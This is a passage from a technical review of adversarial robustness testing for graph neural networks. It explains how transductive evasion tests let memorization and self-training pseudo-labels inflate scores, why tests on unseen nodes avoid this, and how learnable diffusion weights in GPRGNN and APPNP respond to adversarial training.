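The assumption that the attacker may leave the graph unchanged matters only in step 1, but the result can fail without it. Suppose a graph consists of two test papers on different subjects, with a citation between them, and the attacker has to make exactly one change, which can only be to delete the citation. On the original graph, a GCN averages the same two sets of words for both papers, so it assigns them the same class and gets at least one wrong, whatever its weights. After the deletion, each paper has only its own words, and a GCN can get both right. The stored-graph model would still use the deleted citation and get at least one wrong. In practice this case hardly matters because, as Gosch and colleagues point out, all the common definitions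 of a budget let the attacker do nothing.

The assumption about $\theta^*$ is much less realistic. $L_{0/1}$ counts errors on the test nodes, whose labels are unavailable during training, so no training procedure can minimize it directly. Proposition 2 therefore compares two ideal solutions without showing how to find either one. Proposition 1 avoids this problem because it applies to any trained GNN.

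### Is a GNN with a memory still a GNN?

However, the two sides of the inequality in Proposition 2 describe different kinds of model. Adversarial training adjusts the weights of $f_\theta$, but changing the weights cannot add a saved graph and a step that swaps it in. So the proof does not establish that an ordinary GNN can reach the same optimum, let alone that adversarial training would lead it there.

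The gap can be large. With a budget of four changes, an attacker can add all four missing edges to the four-paper graph, linking every paper to every other. A GCN then averages the same four sets of words for each paper, so whatever its weights, it puts A and D in the same class and gets one of them wrong. The stored-graph model gets both right, which makes it strictly better on this graph than any GCN adversarial training could find.

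The objection holds for a GCN, which always mixes a node's words with those of its neighbors. But a GNN that can learn to give neighbors no weight can become an MLP, and an MLP can learn the lookup table. Gosch and colleagues trained such a GNN, and it came very close to this solution.

The argument holds even if ordinary GNNs memorize nothing, because it is about the test. Two models may both keep 80% accuracy under a transductive attack, one because it has learned to discount suspicious neighbors and the other because it has stored its earlier predictions. Any stronger attack on the same nodes would also give them equal scores. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that a model can resist harmful edges in a graph it hasn't already seen.

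A low score is easier to interpret than a high one. If accuracy falls under a transductive attack, the attacker has found edges that fool the model, and memorization can't explain the drop. The 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues still uses the transductive setting for evasion attacks. The success rates of its attacks on a plain GCN are good evidence that the GCN is fragile. Its results for defenses are harder to interpret, although a defense that never trains on predicted labels for the test nodes has no obvious way to learn the lookup table.

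### When the owner of a clean graph needs a robust model

The stored-graph model would be the sensible choice for some owners, even though it sounds like cheating. Someone who has a clean copy of Cora and wants to know the subjects of its papers can run a GCN once and save the answers. If an attacker later alters the graph, the owner has no reason to run the model again, and so doesn't need it to be robust. A transductive evasion test measures how well a model copes with this situation.

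Zheng and colleagues had raised a similar problem for poisoning attacks that try to keep the altered graph close to the original. Defenders who have the original can train on it. Without it, they can't compare the two graphs, so the attacker has little reason to keep them similar. Defenders without the original do face a real threat, but a stored graph would not help them, because their copy would already contain the attacker's edges.

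The owner of a clean graph needs a robust model when the graph also changes for legitimate reasons. Suppose a social network classifies accounts as genuine or spam. Fake friendships can't change saved answers, but saved answers don't cover new accounts and can go out of date for older ones. If a spammer hijacks a genuine account, its saved answer is still "genuine", even if its new connections make the takeover obvious. The owner therefore wants new edges to influence the predictions, but then an attacker can hide harmful edges among the legitimate ones. Gosch and colleagues argue more generally that robustness to evasion attacks matters most where the existing data can change naturally, because only then is it realistic to suppose that some of the change is malicious.

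A test of robustness should therefore include data that the model did not see in training, as well as the attack. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) had already concluded from the definition of evasion that the GNN has to learn in the inductive setting. Memorization can still help there, because a model can restore the original edges between two nodes that it saw in training. *EvA* therefore leaves such edges out of its search and considers only changes that touch at least one of the nodes under attack. A memorized graph contains no edges for a node added after training, so the model has to assess that node's edges without a stored original.

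## How much of the early robustness came from pseudo-labels?

None of the early defenses came with a stored graph, but the pseudo-labels that Xu and colleagues used can put much of the same information into a network's weights.

### Self-training, with and without an attack

Self-training is an established technique for data with few labels. A first model learns from the true labels and predicts the missing ones, and a second model learns from both. With the 140 labeled papers that Xu and colleagues used on Cora, it works like this:

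1. Train an ordinary GNN on the clean graph, using the true subjects of the 140 papers.
2. Run this network on the clean graph and record the subject it predicts for each of the other 2,568 papers. These predictions are the pseudo-labels.
3. Combine the 140 true labels with the 2,568 pseudo-labels.
4. Start a new network with random weights and train it on all 2,708 papers.

About 95% of the labels in the last step are predictions, so the technique depends on a fairly accurate first model. Xu and colleagues' ordinary GCN misclassified 18.2% of the test papers. At that rate, about 2,100 of the pseudo-labels would be right and 470 wrong.

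Adversarial training changes only the fourth step. The new network now trains on attacked graphs, while the pseudo-labels still come from the clean one. Gosch and colleagues write the combined goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\tilde{G} \in B(G)} \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i,\, y_i\big) + \sum_{i=m+1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i,\, \hat{y}_i\big) \Big\}, \qquad \hat{y}_i = f_{\theta'}(G)_i.$$

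Here $f_{\theta'}$ is the first model and $f_\theta$ is the second. The first sum is the usual adversarial training loss on the $m$ papers with true labels. The second sum adds every other paper in the graph, using its pseudo-label $\hat{y}_i$. In a transductive test, those other papers include all the test papers.

### How the clean graph leaks into the test

This procedure reveals what the first model predicted for the test papers while their citations were still intact, but never the papers' true subjects.

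In the four-paper example, suppose A's own words were slightly misleading and scored −0.5 instead of +1. A model that used only the words would classify A as a theory paper. On the clean graph, A and B cite each other, so averaging −0.5 with B's +2 gives A a score of +0.75. The first model therefore correctly labels A "neural networks", and the second model trains on A's words with that label. It can learn to give those particular words a positive score. If an attacker later deletes the citation between A and B, the second model's weights still reflect the label that the citation helped produce.

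Adversarial training also prepares the second model for the attack it will face at test time. During training, the inner search starts from the clean graph and attacks the predictions for the test papers, and the outer step adjusts the weights until those predictions hold. At test time, the attacker starts from the same clean graph and targets the same papers.

Self-training is acceptable in an ordinary transductive test, where every method may use the unlabeled papers and their citations. It becomes a problem when the test is meant to measure how well a model copes with damaged citations, because the model trained on the pseudo-labels has already learned from predictions based on the undamaged ones.

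The training also preserves the first model's mistakes. If a paper's pseudo-label is wrong, an edge change that moves the prediction toward the paper's true subject raises the loss, so the inner search counts it as an attack and the outer step trains the network to resist it. A network that learned every pseudo-label would be exactly as accurate as the first model on the test papers.

### The paper omits the step, but the code documents it

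In their 2019 paper, Xu and colleagues do not say that the defense trains on pseudo-labels. They don't mention predicted labels when they describe robust training or the defense experiments. They mention them only in the attack experiments, where they use labels from a separate pre-trained model for evaluation instead of the true test labels. That concerns how to measure an attack, so a reader could not infer from it that the defense also learns from predictions.

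The released code gives more detail. In its README, Xu and colleagues tell anyone who wants a robust Cora model to train an ordinary one first "to get the predicted labels". The script for the ordinary model, *train.py*, runs the trained network on the clean graph and takes the most likely class for every node. It then restores the true labels for the training nodes only and saves the whole list to a file, so every other node, including each test node, keeps its predicted label. The script also loads the true test labels, but uses them only to calculate the test loss and accuracy.

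Because of this omission, someone reproducing the method from the paper alone would run adversarial training on 140 labels, which is a different procedure and turned out to be much less effective.

### Four ways to train the same network

Xu and colleagues compared an ordinary GCN with one trained using their full procedure, so we can't tell from their results which part helped. Gosch and colleagues separated the parts by training a GCN on transductive Cora in four ways. They used 20 labeled papers per class for training and another 20 for validation, and tested on the rest. For adversarial training, they used PGD with a budget of 10% of the edges.

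| Training | Labels | Graph used to train the final model | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | True labels only | Clean | Baseline |
| Adversarial | True labels only | Attacked | Can be lower than the baseline |
| Self-training | True labels and pseudo-labels | Clean | Most of the total gain |
| Both | True labels and pseudo-labels | Attacked | Slightly higher than with self-training alone |

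Self-training alone produced most of the robustness gain, even though the network was never trained on an attacked graph. Adversarial training added only a little more.

Gosch and colleagues call it surprising that adversarial training alone can reduce robustness, and they don't explain it. The small number of labels may be part of the reason. Without pseudo-labels, the training attack only searches for edges that hurt the classification of the 140 labeled papers. The GCN has about 92,000 weights, so it can easily learn to protect those papers in a way that doesn't carry over to the others.

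Pseudo-labels give the network many more papers to learn from, so some of their benefit probably has nothing to do with the leak. Self-training alone also made networks more robust on papers absent from training, where no leak was possible. The four-way comparison shows that self-training was the main cause of the robustness, but it can't show how much of that effect came from memorization, because better weights and memorized predictions both raise the score in a transductive test.

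It also doesn't give an exact breakdown of the 2019 result, in which the full procedure cut the error on attacked Cora from 28.0% to 22.0%, because Gosch and colleagues trained a larger GCN, with 64 hidden units instead of 32, and used a different attack loss. We therefore can't conclude that, say, five of those six points came from pseudo-labels. But the original experiments contain no evidence that adversarial training contributed much by itself, so the burden of proof is now on anyone who claims it did.

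Pseudo-labels could also explain another result from 2019, in which adversarial training with a 5% budget seemed to add robustness while leaving the clean error almost unchanged. A network that learns to reproduce an ordinary GCN's predictions should have about the same clean error as that GCN. The match became worse with larger training budgets, so the adversarially trained network was not a perfect copy.

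Gosch and colleagues repeated the comparison with other GNN designs on Cora, with a training budget of 5%, and on Citeseer, with a budget of 10%. Self-training remained the main source of robustness. They conclude that the finding does not depend on the architecture, dataset or attack strength, but two citation graphs and two fairly small budgets are limited evidence for such a broad claim. Their tests do cover the conditions of the main 2019 experiment, which used the same two graphs and a 5% budget.

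Mujkanovic and colleagues had already reached a similar view. They left adversarial training out of their study of seven defenses, partly because its gains so far had come from "additional and orthogonal tricks such as self-training", and they cited the 2019 paper as the example. They reported no experiment to support this, and their view is not independent confirmation, because Simon Geisler and Stephan Günnemann co-wrote both papers.

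### Near-perfect robustness from memorized pairs

An ordinary GCN can't make full use of the leak because it can't ignore a paper's neighbors. Gosch and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with GPRGNN, which learns how much weight to give a paper's own words and the words of papers at each distance from it. They combined self-training with adversarial training at a budget of 100%, which allows as many changes as the graph has edges, enough to delete every citation.

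The next table gives the percentage accuracy of the trained GPRGNN on transductive Cora. PR-BCD is similar to PGD but uses less memory, and the greedy attack changes one edge at a time.

| Attack | No changes | 5% of edges | 25% of edges | 50% of edges | 100% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.0 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.7 | 81.7 |
| PR-BCD | 82.0 | 81.8 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 81.4 |
| Greedy | 82.0 | 81.8 | 81.3 | 81.0 | 80.6 |

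Even the most damaging of these attacks lowered GPRGNN's accuracy by only 1.4 points, whereas a GCN given the same training lost accuracy rapidly as the attack grew. GPRGNN's accuracy also fell only slightly on two other graphs under the greedy attack with 100% of edges changed, from 81.8% to 80.9% on Cora ML and from 71.8% to 71.0% on Citeseer.

The combined loss explains how this is possible. Suppose the network gives its neighbors no weight, so that its prediction for paper $i$ is a function $g_\theta(x_i)$ of that paper's words $x_i$ alone. The attacked graph then drops out of the formula, and the inner maximum has nothing left to maximize:

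$$\min_{\theta} \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(g_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \sum_{i=m+1}^{N} \ell\big(g_\theta(x_i),\, \hat{y}_i\big) \Big\}.$$

This leaves an ordinary fitting problem with one pair of words and label for each paper. GPRGNN processes the words with an MLP that has about 92,000 weights, which is ample for a few thousand pairs. The attack in every training step is so strong that the citations don't reliably predict the pseudo-labels. The words never change, so training favors weights that ignore the citations. The network in effect learns the lookup table from the four-paper example. Gosch and colleagues describe it as imitating an MLP and memorizing the pairs it saw in training.

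The small losses under attack mean that GPRGNN still gave a node's neighbors a little weight, so it isn't a perfect lookup table. The greedy attack exploited that weight better than PGD did, although PGD is usually stronger.

The pseudo-labels are essential to this solution. Kipf and Welling's MLP, which also used only the words but learned from 140 true labels, reached 55.1% on Cora. Without pseudo-labels, a GPRGNN that ignored the citations would be in much the same position. The extra 27 points come mostly from the clean citations, by way of the first model's predictions. (The two experiments used different splits, so the gap is approximate.)

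This also suggests checking any transductive result of this kind by training a plain MLP on the same pseudo-labels, which takes little compute. If the MLP matches the defended GNN under attack, the score is not evidence that the GNN has learned to use citations safely.

The GPRGNN experiment shows that adversarial training can find the memorizing solution on its own when the network is flexible enough. In the stored-graph model of Proposition 1, the memory had to be built by hand. The experiment does not prove that the 2019 network worked by memorization. That network still lost 3.9 points under a 5% attack, so it was far from a lookup table.

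### Eight studies with the same kind of test

The eight transductive studies that Gosch and colleagues list differ in what the attacker could change:

- Deng, Dong and Zhu (2019), *Batch Virtual Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*: node features.
- Feng, He and colleagues (2019), *Graph Adversarial Training*: node features.
- Jin and Zhang (2019), *Latent Adversarial Training of Graph Convolution Networks*: edges and node features.
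- Xu and colleagues, in the 2019 paper discussed above: edges.
- Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), *Towards an Efficient and General Framework of Robust Training for Graph Neural Networks*: edges.
- Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), *Smoothing Adversarial Training for GNN*: edges.
- Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), *Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network*: edges and node features.
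- Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), *Learning Robust Representation through Graph Adversarial Contrastive Learning*: edges, in both evasion and poisoning attacks.

The stored-graph argument applies to the evasion tests in all eight, because a saved copy of the graph contains the clean features as well as the clean edges. It does not apply to the poisoning attacks that Guo and colleagues studied.

Memorized pairs of words and labels are a narrower concern because they protect a network only as long as the words stay the same, so they are less useful in the four studies where the attacker could change node features. Gosch and colleagues write that the earlier studies usually used self-training, but they name only the two by Xu and coauthors as examples. They also consider those two the only ones that literally apply adversarial training to edge changes, by working directly on the min-max problem.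 The four-way comparison by Gosch and colleagues tests that approach, and nobody has measured how much pseudo-labels contributed to the results of the other six studies.

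## What does testing on unseen nodes repair?

A stored graph and a table of pseudo-labels both depend on having the test nodes in the training graph. If the test nodes arrive only after training, the defender cannot store anything about them during training.

### The error on a graph that does not exist yet

Gosch and colleagues start from a training graph $G$ with $n$ nodes, some of which have labels $y$. After training, a larger graph $G'$ appears, with true labels $y'$. It contains the old nodes and some additional ones, and the set $I$ holds the new nodes. Nobody knows in advance which nodes will arrive or what they will connect to, so $G'$ is a random draw from a distribution $D(G, y)$ that depends on the training graph. The clean error is the expected number of mistakes on the new nodes:

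$$L_{0/1}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(G',\,y') \sim D(G,\,y)} \sum_{i \in I} \mathbb{1}\big[f(G')_i \neq y'_i\big].$$

For the robust error, an attacker alters each graph after it appears:

$$L_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(G',\,y') \sim D(G,\,y)} \max_{\tilde{G}' \in B(G')} \sum_{i \in I} \mathbb{1}\big[f(\tilde{G}')_i \neq y'_i\big].$$

The published formula has the clean graph $G'$ inside the sum, which must be a misprint, because the sum would then not depend on the edges the attacker chooses. The maximum is inside the expectation, so the attacker sees the new nodes before choosing any edges, while the defender must fix the weights before the new nodes exist.

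The same formulas cover two other situations. In the first, the graph evolves and the old nodes can change too, so $I$ includes them. In the second, the new graph is unrelated to the old one, as when a bank trains a model on one country's transactions and uses it on another's.

### Where the memorization proof breaks

According to Proposition 1, a model with a stored graph makes as few errors under attack as the ordinary model makes on the clean graph. But the stored graph has no entry for a new node, so the model needs a fallback, such as classifying it by its words alone. Edge changes still can't affect the model's predictions, so its clean and robust errors remain equal, but they no longer match the ordinary model's clean error.

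Suppose again that A's own words are misleading and score −0.5. When A joins the graph with its citation to B, an ordinary GNN scores it +0.75 and classifies it correctly, but the model with the stored graph scores it −0.5 and misclassifies it before any attack.

This also means that the third step in the proof of Proposition 2 no longer works, because it used the equality to show that memorization reaches the lowest possible error. The first two steps still hold because averaging over graphs preserves their inequalities. The ordinary model's lowest clean error is still a lower limit on its robust error, but memorization is no longer a general way to reach it.

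The failure occurs because the defender doesn't know the new nodes and their edges. Gosch and colleagues attribute it to the expectations in the formulas, but an expectation over a single known graph would change nothing. Perfect robustness is still possible in special cases. For example, an MLP would achieve it if a paper's subject depended only on its words, but only by learning something that carries over to new papers.

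### How to hold the test nodes back

For most of their citation graphs, Gosch and colleagues draw 20 labeled nodes per class for training, another 20 per class for validation, and 10% of all nodes for testing, with the same class proportions as the full graph. The remaining nodes stay in the training graph without labels. The validation nodes join the graph when the researchers decide whether to stop training, and the test nodes join for the final evaluation. On Cora ML, which has 2,810 nodes in seven classes, this gives the following numbers.

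| Cora ML | Transductive split | Inductive split |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled training nodes | 140 | 140 |
| Validation nodes | 140 | 140 |
| Test nodes | 2,530 | 281 |
| Unlabeled training nodes that are not test nodes | 0 | 2,249 |
| Nodes in the graph during training | 2,810 | 2,389 |

The inductive split has two drawbacks. Removing 15% of the nodes also removes their edges, so the training graph keeps only about 72% of the original edges, and the model trains on a sparser graph than the one it is tested on. The test set is also much smaller. If a model's accuracy is 80%, the sampling error for one split is about 2.4 percentage points with 281 test nodes, but only 0.8 points with 2,530. Averaging over three random splits, as Gosch and colleagues do, reduces this error but does not remove it.

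A random split also only roughly imitates how a graph grows. A randomly chosen test paper may be an old one that many training papers cite, whereas a new paper is usually linked only to the papers it cites. The experiments on arXiv, a citation graph with about 170,000 papers, used a split by time, which is closer to how new papers would reach a model.

### Why self-training is now fair

In the inductive setting, the first model labels the 2,249 unlabeled training nodes on Cora ML. It has no access to the test nodes or their edges, so its pseudo-labels can't contain its clean-graph predictions for those nodes. Gosch and colleagues therefore kept self-training in their later experiments. Self-training gives the second model about 17 times as many labels, and any resulting gain on the test nodes has to come from better weights.

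This holds only if the test set excludes the old nodes. In an evolving graph, the old nodes count toward the error, and the second model has already trained on their words and pseudo-labels. The leak returns for every old node whose words and class stay the same. A fair test should therefore report the errors on old and new nodes separately.

### What a defender can still remember

When a graph grows, a model can still restore the original edges between old nodes while leaving every edge that touches a new node unchanged. In the four-paper example, suppose the model was trained on B, C and D, and A has just joined. A's own words again score +1.

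| Attacker's change | A's score, plain model | A's score, old edges restored |
|---|---|---|
| A–C added | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| A–D added | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| A–B deleted | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| B–C added | −0.25 | +1.5 |
| B–D added | +0.25 | +1.5 |
| C–D deleted | +1.5 | +1.5 |

Three of the six changes make the plain model misclassify A. Restoring the old edges prevents only one of these misclassifications, the one caused by the false citation between B and C.

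In this setting, restoration can never make a model worse. Let $\hat{f}$ be the model $f$ with restoration, and suppose that only the attacker changes edges between old nodes. Restoration then leaves a clean graph as it is. On an attacked graph it only undoes changes, so the result is still within the attacker's budget. The worst case for $\hat{f}$ is therefore one of the cases that $f$ already had to face:

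$$L_{0/1}(\hat{f}) = L_{0/1}(f), \qquad L_{\text{adv}}(\hat{f}) \le L_{\text{adv}}(f).$$

The gain is probably small against an attacker who knows about the restoration. On Cora ML, about 750,000 pairs of nodes include at least one test node, and the attacker can use the whole budget on those pairs. Gosch and colleagues set that budget relative to the test nodes' connections, so a 10% budget allows about 80 changes. They did not test restoration, and their attacks, unlike those in *EvA*, may also change edges between old nodes.

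Restoring old connections suits citation graphs because a published paper's reference list rarely changes. On a social network, existing members keep making new friends, so a model that restored their old connections would discard real friendships along with the attacker's changes.

Memorization can also help when a graph contains duplicate nodes. If a test paper has an identical copy in the training graph, a lookup table can classify it from its words. Zheng and colleagues used a version of Cora without duplicates and with different word features because they considered the original prone to information leakage. Gosch and colleagues removed duplicates from Squirrel, one of their non-citation graphs, but don't mention doing so for Cora.

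### Two earlier warnings

Gosch and colleagues credit two earlier papers with noticing the memorization problem. In 2021, Zheng and colleagues called the transductive contest at KDD "an imperfect setting". Their own benchmark uses 60% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 30% for testing. The test nodes are split into three equal groups, each harder to attack than the last. In their version of Cora, the nodes in these groups average 1.5, 3.0 and 5.2 neighbors.

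Scholten and colleagues gave the other warning in their work on certificates, which already used the inductive split described above. The two teams shared members, so the idea was more carried over from certificates to adversarial training than discovered independently.

Gosch and colleagues also describe themselves too broadly as the first to study adversarial training in the inductive setting. Zheng and colleagues had already included an adapted form in their benchmark and reported that it generally made ordinary GNNs more robust on all five of their graphs.

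A test on unseen nodes still needs a strong attack. Zheng and colleagues held the test nodes out of training, but their attackers did not know the defended model and had to transfer attacks from another one. Mujkanovic and colleagues used adaptive attacks in their evasion experiments, but on the same graph they had used for training. Their main finding, that most defenses fail, still stands because it is based on low scores. Gosch and colleagues combined unseen nodes with adaptive attacks.

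### Why poisoning is different

For poisoning attacks, the transductive setting remains natural. Mujkanovic and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\tilde{G} \in B(G)} \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde{G}),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\tilde{G}),\, y\big).$$

The defender trains and predicts on the altered graph $\tilde{G}$, so the test nodes can be present throughout without the defender seeing their clean edges.

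Adversarial training is a poor fit for this problem because its inner search is supposed to start from a clean graph, and a defender who has one can simply train on it. Otherwise, the search has to start from the poisoned graph. If the attacker has made $\Delta$ changes and the defender trains with the same budget, the search range includes the true graph. But the target of the search is the graph with the highest loss, which can be up to $2\Delta$ changes away from the true one.

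Self-training could make matters worse, because adversarial training also teaches the network to keep wrong pseudo-labels when edges change. Suppose an attacker adds the edge between A and C before training, and the first model again gives A a score of −1.7, so A's pseudo-label is "theory". Deleting the false edge would raise A's score to +1.5 and contradict that label, so adversarial training teaches the network to classify A as a theory paper even without the false edge.

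This reasoning follows from the training formula, and Gosch and colleagues ran no poisoning experiments that could show how large the effect is. The effect also depends on wrong pseudo-labels, so training only on true labels would avoid it. Adversarial training might even help against poisoning if it made the network rely less on edges in general. But a convincing test would require a lot of computation, because the strongest poisoning attacks compute gradients through the whole training process, which here includes a new attack at every step.

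### Have newer papers changed their tests?

*EvA* (2025) tests evasion on unseen nodes, while the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues keeps the transductive setting.

*GJDNet* is harder to classify. In it, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a GNN that filters out neighbors with unusual features and rejects nodes that fit no class well. They test it with random edge changes, with Nettack, which attacks individual nodes, and with a "Min-Max" attack on the whole graph. They don't say whether these attacks come before or after training, and they describe no split that holds test nodes out of the graph. The name "Min-Max" suggests the poisoning attack of Xu and colleagues, in which case a transductive test would be appropriate.

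If the attacks are evasion attacks, the test does not rule out memorization, but GJDNet has no obvious way to exploit this because its training loss uses only true labels. A bigger concern is that the attack may be weak. With 5% of Cora's edges changed, the Min-Max attack lowered a plain GCN's accuracy by only 0.7 points, from 83.3% to 82.5%. The evasion attack of Xu and colleagues lowered a GCN's accuracy by 9.8 points at the same budget, although on a different split. GJDNet's accuracy fell by 0.2 points, from 85.6% to 85.5%, but this is little evidence of how it would perform under a strong attack.

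Three papers are too few to show how common inductive tests have become. One reason to keep using the transductive setting is that new results have to be comparable with old ones. Even Scholten and colleagues, who had warned against it, returned to it when they compared the speed of their certificates with that of an earlier method.

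## How does a learnable graph diffusion help?

Adversarial training can succeed on unseen nodes only if some setting of the network's weights makes it robust to false edges. A GCN has few such settings because its averaging rule is fixed, so Gosch and colleagues used networks that learn how much a node's neighbors should count. One of them is GPRGNN, the network that memorized Cora in their transductive experiment.

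### A weighted sum over steps

These networks work in two stages. An MLP first gives each node a score for every class, using only that node's features. The network then spreads the scores along the edges, which researchers call diffusion, and adds up what arrives after each number of steps:

$$Z = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k L^k H\Big), \qquad H_i = f_\theta(x_i).$$

$H$ has one row per node and one column per class. Row $H_i$ holds the scores that the MLP $f_\theta$ computes from the features $x_i$. $L$ is an $N \times N$ matrix whose entry for nodes $i$ and $j$ is $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ if they share an edge and 0 otherwise. Multiplying $H$ by $L$ gives each node roughly the average of its neighbors' scores, and multiplying $k$ times gives it scores passed along $k$ edges. The model adds up these scores for each $k$ up to $K$, weighted by the diffusion weight $\gamma_k$, and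 the softmax turns each node's totals into class probabilities.

Several older networks fit this formula with weights that never change.

| Network | $\gamma_0$ | $\gamma_1$ | $\gamma_2$ | Later weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One GCN layer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| APPNP | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.081 | shrink to 0.039 at $\gamma_9$, then $\gamma_{10}$ = 0.349 |
| GPRGNN | learned | learned | learned | learned |

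Although $\gamma_0 = 0$ in a GCN layer, the layer still uses a node's own features because its version of $L$ includes each node as its own neighbor. GPRGNN and APPNP use the same version of $L$.

Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Predict then Propagate*, designed APPNP to reach distant nodes. Averaging many times normally washes out the differences between nodes, until the result no longer reflects where in the graph a node is. APPNP avoids this by mixing a share $\alpha$ of the original scores back in at every step:

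$$Z^{(k+1)} = (1-\alpha)\, L Z^{(k)} + \alpha H.$$

Expanding this recursion gives $\gamma_k = \alpha(1-\alpha)^k$ for $k < K$ and $\gamma_K = (1-\alpha)^K$. The table uses $\alpha = 0.1$ and $K = 10$, as in Gosch and colleagues' experiments. These coefficients are not trainable, so adversarial training cannot lower the 90% of the total weight assigned to $\gamma_1$ through $\gamma_K$.

*Adaptive Universal Generalized PageRank Graph Neural Network* (Chien, Peng et al., 2020) introduced GPRGNN, which learns the diffusion weights together with the MLP and allows them to be negative. With $K = 10$, this adds only 11 parameters. The aim was to improve accuracy on graphs where linked nodes usually belong to different classes. On Squirrel, one such graph of Wikipedia pages, GPRGNN reached 49.9% accuracy and APPNP 34.8%. On Cora, the two were practically equal, at 79.5% and 79.4%. Learned weights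 therefore add little on a citation graph when there is no attack.

### A node that loses its neighbors

An example with one step of diffusion shows how learnable diffusion helps under attack. A node has two neighbors, and $L$ averages their scores, excluding the node's own. The output is $\gamma_0 h + \gamma_1 s$, where $h$ is the node's own score and $s$ is the neighbors' average. The correct class is positive throughout.

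| Situation | Own score | Neighbors' average | Output with weights (0.2, 0.8) | Output with weights (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | +1 | +1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Attacker replaces both neighbors | +1 | −1 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Misleading features, true neighbors | −1 | +1 | +0.6 | −0.2 |

On the clean graph, the two pairs of weights give the same output. If an attacker replaces both edges with edges to nodes that score −1, the weights (0.2, 0.8) give a wrong prediction and (0.6, 0.4) a right one. A GCN layer would also predict wrongly. If all the nodes have the same number of neighbors, it gives the node itself one third of the weight and its neighbors two thirds, so its output would be −0.33.

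The last row shows the drawback of a large $\gamma_0$. The node's own features point to the wrong class, and its true neighbors correct the mistake with weights (0.2, 0.8) but not with (0.6, 0.4). No choice of positive weights that add up to 1 can provide both kinds of protection, because the node survives the loss of all its neighbors only if $\gamma_0$ is above one half, and its neighbors can correct it only if $\gamma_0$ is below one half.

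A weaker attacker reduces this conflict. If only one of the two neighbors can be false, their average falls to 0 instead of −1, and the output falls no lower than +0.2 even with the weights (0.2, 0.8). The best weights therefore depend on which attacks the training allows.

### How adversarial training sets the weights

The usual gradient step after each attack now adjusts the diffusion weights along with the MLP. In the example, let the loss be $\ln(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the output. A step of size $\eta$ then changes the weights by

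$$\Delta\gamma_0 = \eta\, p\, h, \qquad \Delta\gamma_1 = \eta\, p\, s, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{z}},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the wrong class.

On the clean graph, $h$ and $s$ are both +1, so the two weights rise by the same amount, and ordinary training on this node favors neither. After the attack, $s$ is −1, and the step moves weight from the neighbors to the node itself. Starting from (0.2, 0.8) with $\eta = 0.5$, one step gives about (0.52, 0.48) and raises the output from −0.6 to about +0.05. A node with misleading features and true neighbors moves the weights the other way, to about (0.02, 0.98). All nodes share the same diffusion weights, so the outcome depends on how many nodes push them each way and how strongly.

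A negative $\gamma_1$ would protect the node from neighbors that score −1, but the attacker would find neighbors that score +1 in the next search. If the attacker can give the node any neighbors with scores between −1 and +1, the worst output is $\gamma_0 h - |\gamma_1|$, so any weight on the neighbors, positive or negative, lowers the worst-case output.

Gosch and colleagues started their real training runs from random diffusion weights. Unlike Chien and colleagues, they always penalized large weights to keep them from growing without limit.

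Sharing the weights also limits GPRGNN, which learns one weight for each number of steps and applies it everywhere in the graph. It cannot reduce the influence of one suspicious neighbor without doing the same to all one-step neighbors, including the genuine ones. Gosch and colleagues also found that on the large arXiv graph, APPNP's fixed weights could do better than learned weights against large attacks.

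### Inspecting the weights by distance

Eleven diffusion weights are much easier to inspect than the thousands of weights in an MLP. The overall size of the diffusion weights means little, because doubling every $\gamma_k$ and halving $H$ gives the same predictions. Gosch and colleagues therefore rescale them so that their absolute values add up to 1, and flip all the signs if necessary to make $\gamma_0$ positive.

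Chien and colleagues trained GPRGNN on artificial graphs whose structure they controlled to check that the weights carry information. The weights shrank after the first few steps when the edges were barely informative about the classes. They grew with distance when linked nodes very often shared a class, and alternated in sign when linked nodes usually differed. On Actor, a real graph of actors who appear together, the largest weight was $\gamma_0$, and a plain MLP was indeed more accurate there than most of the GNNs they tested.

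However, a paper reached in two steps may be less than two citations away, because a path can turn back. Suppose paper A cites B, B cites C, and there are no other citations. With plain averaging, two steps from A lead back to A half of the time and to C the other half. If the weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), A's own score counts for 0.6 of its output instead of 0.5, because half of $\gamma_2$ also goes to A's score.

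On four citation graphs, Gosch and colleagues found that after training against attacks with no limit per node, $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_2$ dominated, $\gamma_4$ was smaller, and the weights for odd numbers of steps were close to zero. They infer that the network relied mainly on each node's own features, which is plausible where neighbors have few edges. In a graph without self-connections, the part of a node's score that returns after two steps is the average of $1/d_j$ over its neighbors, so if each neighbor has ten edges, only a tenth returns and most of $\gamma_2$ goes to other nodes.

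*EvenNet* (2022) builds a similar pattern into the network from the start. To make the network more robust, it learns a weight for each even number of steps and leaves out the odd ones.

### Inspecting the influence between pairs of nodes

The weights and the edges together determine how strongly each node affects every other. Adding up the powers of $L$ before applying them to the scores gives a single table,

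$$T = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k L^k,$$

and the prediction becomes $\text{softmax}(TH)$. The entry $T_{uv}$ is the weight that node $v$'s score has in node $u$'s output. For paper A in the chain of three, the entries are 0.6 for A itself, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C, although A and C share no edge.

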